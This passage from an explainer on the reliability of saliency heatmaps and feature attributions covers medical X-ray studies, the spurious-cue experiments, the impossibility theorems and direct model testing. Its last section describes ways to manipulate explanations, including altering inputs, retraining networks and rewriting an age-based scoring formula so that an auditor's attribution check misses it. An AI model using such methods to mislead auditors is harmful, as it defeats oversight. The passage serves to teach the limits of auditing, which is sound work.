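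*SHAMSUL* (2023) found that Grad-CAM covered much larger areas of chest X-rays than experts had outlined. Its best match for lung opacity had an overlap of only 0.35.

Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the networks or the attribution methods caused the poor results. The results show that these heatmaps can't be relied on to outline disease, but the heatmaps may still accurately show what the networks used, which could include evidence outside the diseased area.

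Comparisons with eye movements have the same limit. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, recorded where five radiologists looked on chest X-rays. On one measure, Grad-CAM matched their gaze about as well as the radiologists matched each other. But radiologists also look at healthy areas to rule out disease, so a match with their gaze doesn't show what determined a network's diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues found a much weaker match for questions about everyday pictures. The rank correlation between Grad-CAM and the areas people looked at to find the answer was 0.136.

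### Cues that nobody suspects

The wolf classifier that relied on snow suggests that heatmaps can show when a model gets the right answer for a bad reason. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether heatmaps still show this when the user doesn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

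To confirm that a network relied on the added cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85 per cent switched and "normal" if, for every cue and class, fewer than 10 per cent did. They then compared the heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The table gives the structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

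| Images and network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, does not rely on it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, does not rely on it | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. On the dog photographs, though, they matched the ideal map almost as closely when the network did not rely on the tag, and the plain gradient's maps matched it slightly more closely. A bright tag therefore doesn't prove that the network relies on it. Part of the similarity may come from large empty areas in both maps, so the difference between the rows is more informative than the scores. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight.

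A user who doesn't know about the tag may have only untagged images, so Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' heatmaps for such images. For the hands, the similarity was 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 with the other methods. They conclude that the heatmaps would not alert the user, although by their own rule of thumb a score below 0.4 means that two maps look rather different. The conclusion is still reasonable, because a user normally has no sound copy of the network to compare with, and an untagged image has no tag for the heatmap to highlight.

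They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw another kind of explanation, and some saw only predictions.

| Network | Warned about possible cues? | Median with SmoothGrad | Median with predictions only |
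|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 4 | 4 |
| Normal | Yes | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious | No | 3 | 4 |
| Spurious | Yes | 3 | 4 |

SmoothGrad lowered the rating of the bad network from 4 to 3, so people became more hesitant but did not reject the network. The only group that did reject it, with a median rating of 2, had received a warning and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user names. The study did not test how people would do with integrated gradients or Grad-CAM.

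*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion and proposes a measure for comparing different kinds of explanation. It argues that explanations often do contain information about an unknown cue, but in a form people tend not to notice. Both positions can be true, since a program could detect a regular difference between heatmaps that looks like noise to a person.

When a user already suspects a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the attribution for images that contain it and for the class it may indicate. A heatmap can therefore help to follow up a suspicion, but it is a poor way to certify that a network has no hidden faults.

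### Why some questions have no answer in the attributions

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some questions about a network, even someone who reads the attributions perfectly may do no better than guessing. The theorem's two main assumptions are that the attribution method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and Shapley values are, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave differently near the input but get the same attribution. Neural networks easily satisfy the second assumption.

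An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and suppose the user wants to know whether a slightly larger x would raise the output. Compare these two networks:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75)

Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so by completeness both attributions are 1. But A is still rising at the input, while B peaked at x = 0.75 and is falling. At x = 1.1, A is 1.1 and B is 0.8.

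Suppose the user sees the attribution of 1 and answers "rising" with probability p. The answer is right for A with probability p and right for B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 for any p, just as they would if the user tossed a coin without looking at the attribution. We can build such a pair for any other attribution value, so no rule for reading the number beats a coin toss in the worst case.

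The theorem depends on the richness assumption. If the user knows that the model is linear, an attribution of 1 means a slope of 1, and the answer is certain. The theorem also describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions are useless for every trained network. Many real networks may behave more like A than like B near a typical input, but the user can't tell from the attribution alone which kind they have.

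The attribution of 1 correctly accounts for the change from the baseline to the input, which is what integrated gradients measures, and the theorem does not contradict this. But it is a mistake to use the attribution for a different question, such as what will happen if the feature changes from its current value. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, the result covers common tasks, including describing how a model behaves near an input, finding spurious features and advising people how to change a decision.

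The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. At x = 1, it is 1 for A and −2 for B, which correctly gives the effect of a small change in x. It can still be wrong about the effect of a larger change. At x = 0.7, B has a slope of 2, but raising x to 1 lowers the output from 1.4 to 1.

Advice about changing a decision also conflicts with stability. Suppose a factory's network accepts a part if a measurement is at least 1 or at most −1, and the factory can move the measurement by at most 1. At 0.01, only an increase can get the part accepted, while at −0.01 only a decrease can. To give the right advice, the attribution's sign has to flip between these two nearly identical parts. A method that never changes abruptly would give both parts attributions close to zero, which wouldn't help the factory.

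### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead defining the task concretely and then running the model on the inputs needed to complete it. For A and B, this means comparing the output at 1.1 with the output at 1. They report that such repeated evaluations can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

Adebayo and colleagues did the same by pasting a tag onto images and counting how many the networks then classified differently. This took only forward passes and, before anyone computed a heatmap, established that the networks relied on the tag. A hospital that suspects its own network relies on tags could run the same test.

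Direct testing is also limited to the changes that someone thinks of trying, and the altered inputs have to be realistic. Testing a few values of a feature can also miss a narrow peak between them. If the output's slope never exceeds L in magnitude and the tested values are h apart, the output between two neighbouring values can rise above the larger result by at most L·h/2. With a slope of at most 2 and steps of 0.1, this limit is 0.1. For a deep network, the known bound on the slope may be too large for this guarantee to be of much use.

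An image has too many pixels to test every combination, so heatmaps remain useful for choosing what to test. In the doctor–nurse case, Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hair. The next step would be to swap the face in a photograph without changing the uniform and see whether the prediction changed. If it didn't, the user should drop the suspicion that the model relied on the face, however bright the face was in the heatmap.

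### Heatmaps changed on purpose

Nobody in the examples so far was trying to deceive the user. But people can change a heatmap while keeping the predictions the same or nearly the same, by altering either the input or the network. Hiding the cat in the heatmap of a digit involved altering both.

Small changes to the input can manipulate a heatmap because a deep network's gradients can change much faster than its output. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to photographs that turned the heatmap into a picture of their choice and left the output almost unchanged. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) instead retrained image classifiers to produce misleading heatmaps, with little loss of accuracy.

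The second kind of change can hide a feature. Suppose a company records each employee's age when hired, x_1, years in the job, x_2, and current age, x_3. It scores employees by F = −x_3, which penalises only current age. For every real person, x_3 = x_1 + x_2, so adding x_3 − x_1 − x_2 to the formula leaves everyone's score the same but turns the formula into G = −x_1 − x_2.

Under both formulas, an employee hired at 40 who is now 60 scores 30 lower than the baseline, someone hired today at 30. Integrated gradients attributes the whole −30 to current age under F, but under G it attributes −10 to age when hired, −20 to years in the job and 0 to current age. An auditor who checked only the attribution to current age would clear G, even though it gives every employee the same score as F.

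The axioms don't prevent this. F and G give different scores for impossible inputs, such as a 30-year-old hired at 40, so they are different functions and implementation invariance doesn't require their attributions to be equal. A direct test that changes only x_3 can mislead in the same way, because G doesn't depend on x_3. The auditor has to change the features together, as they change in life. Five more years in the job also make the employee five years older, and the score then falls by 5 under either formula.
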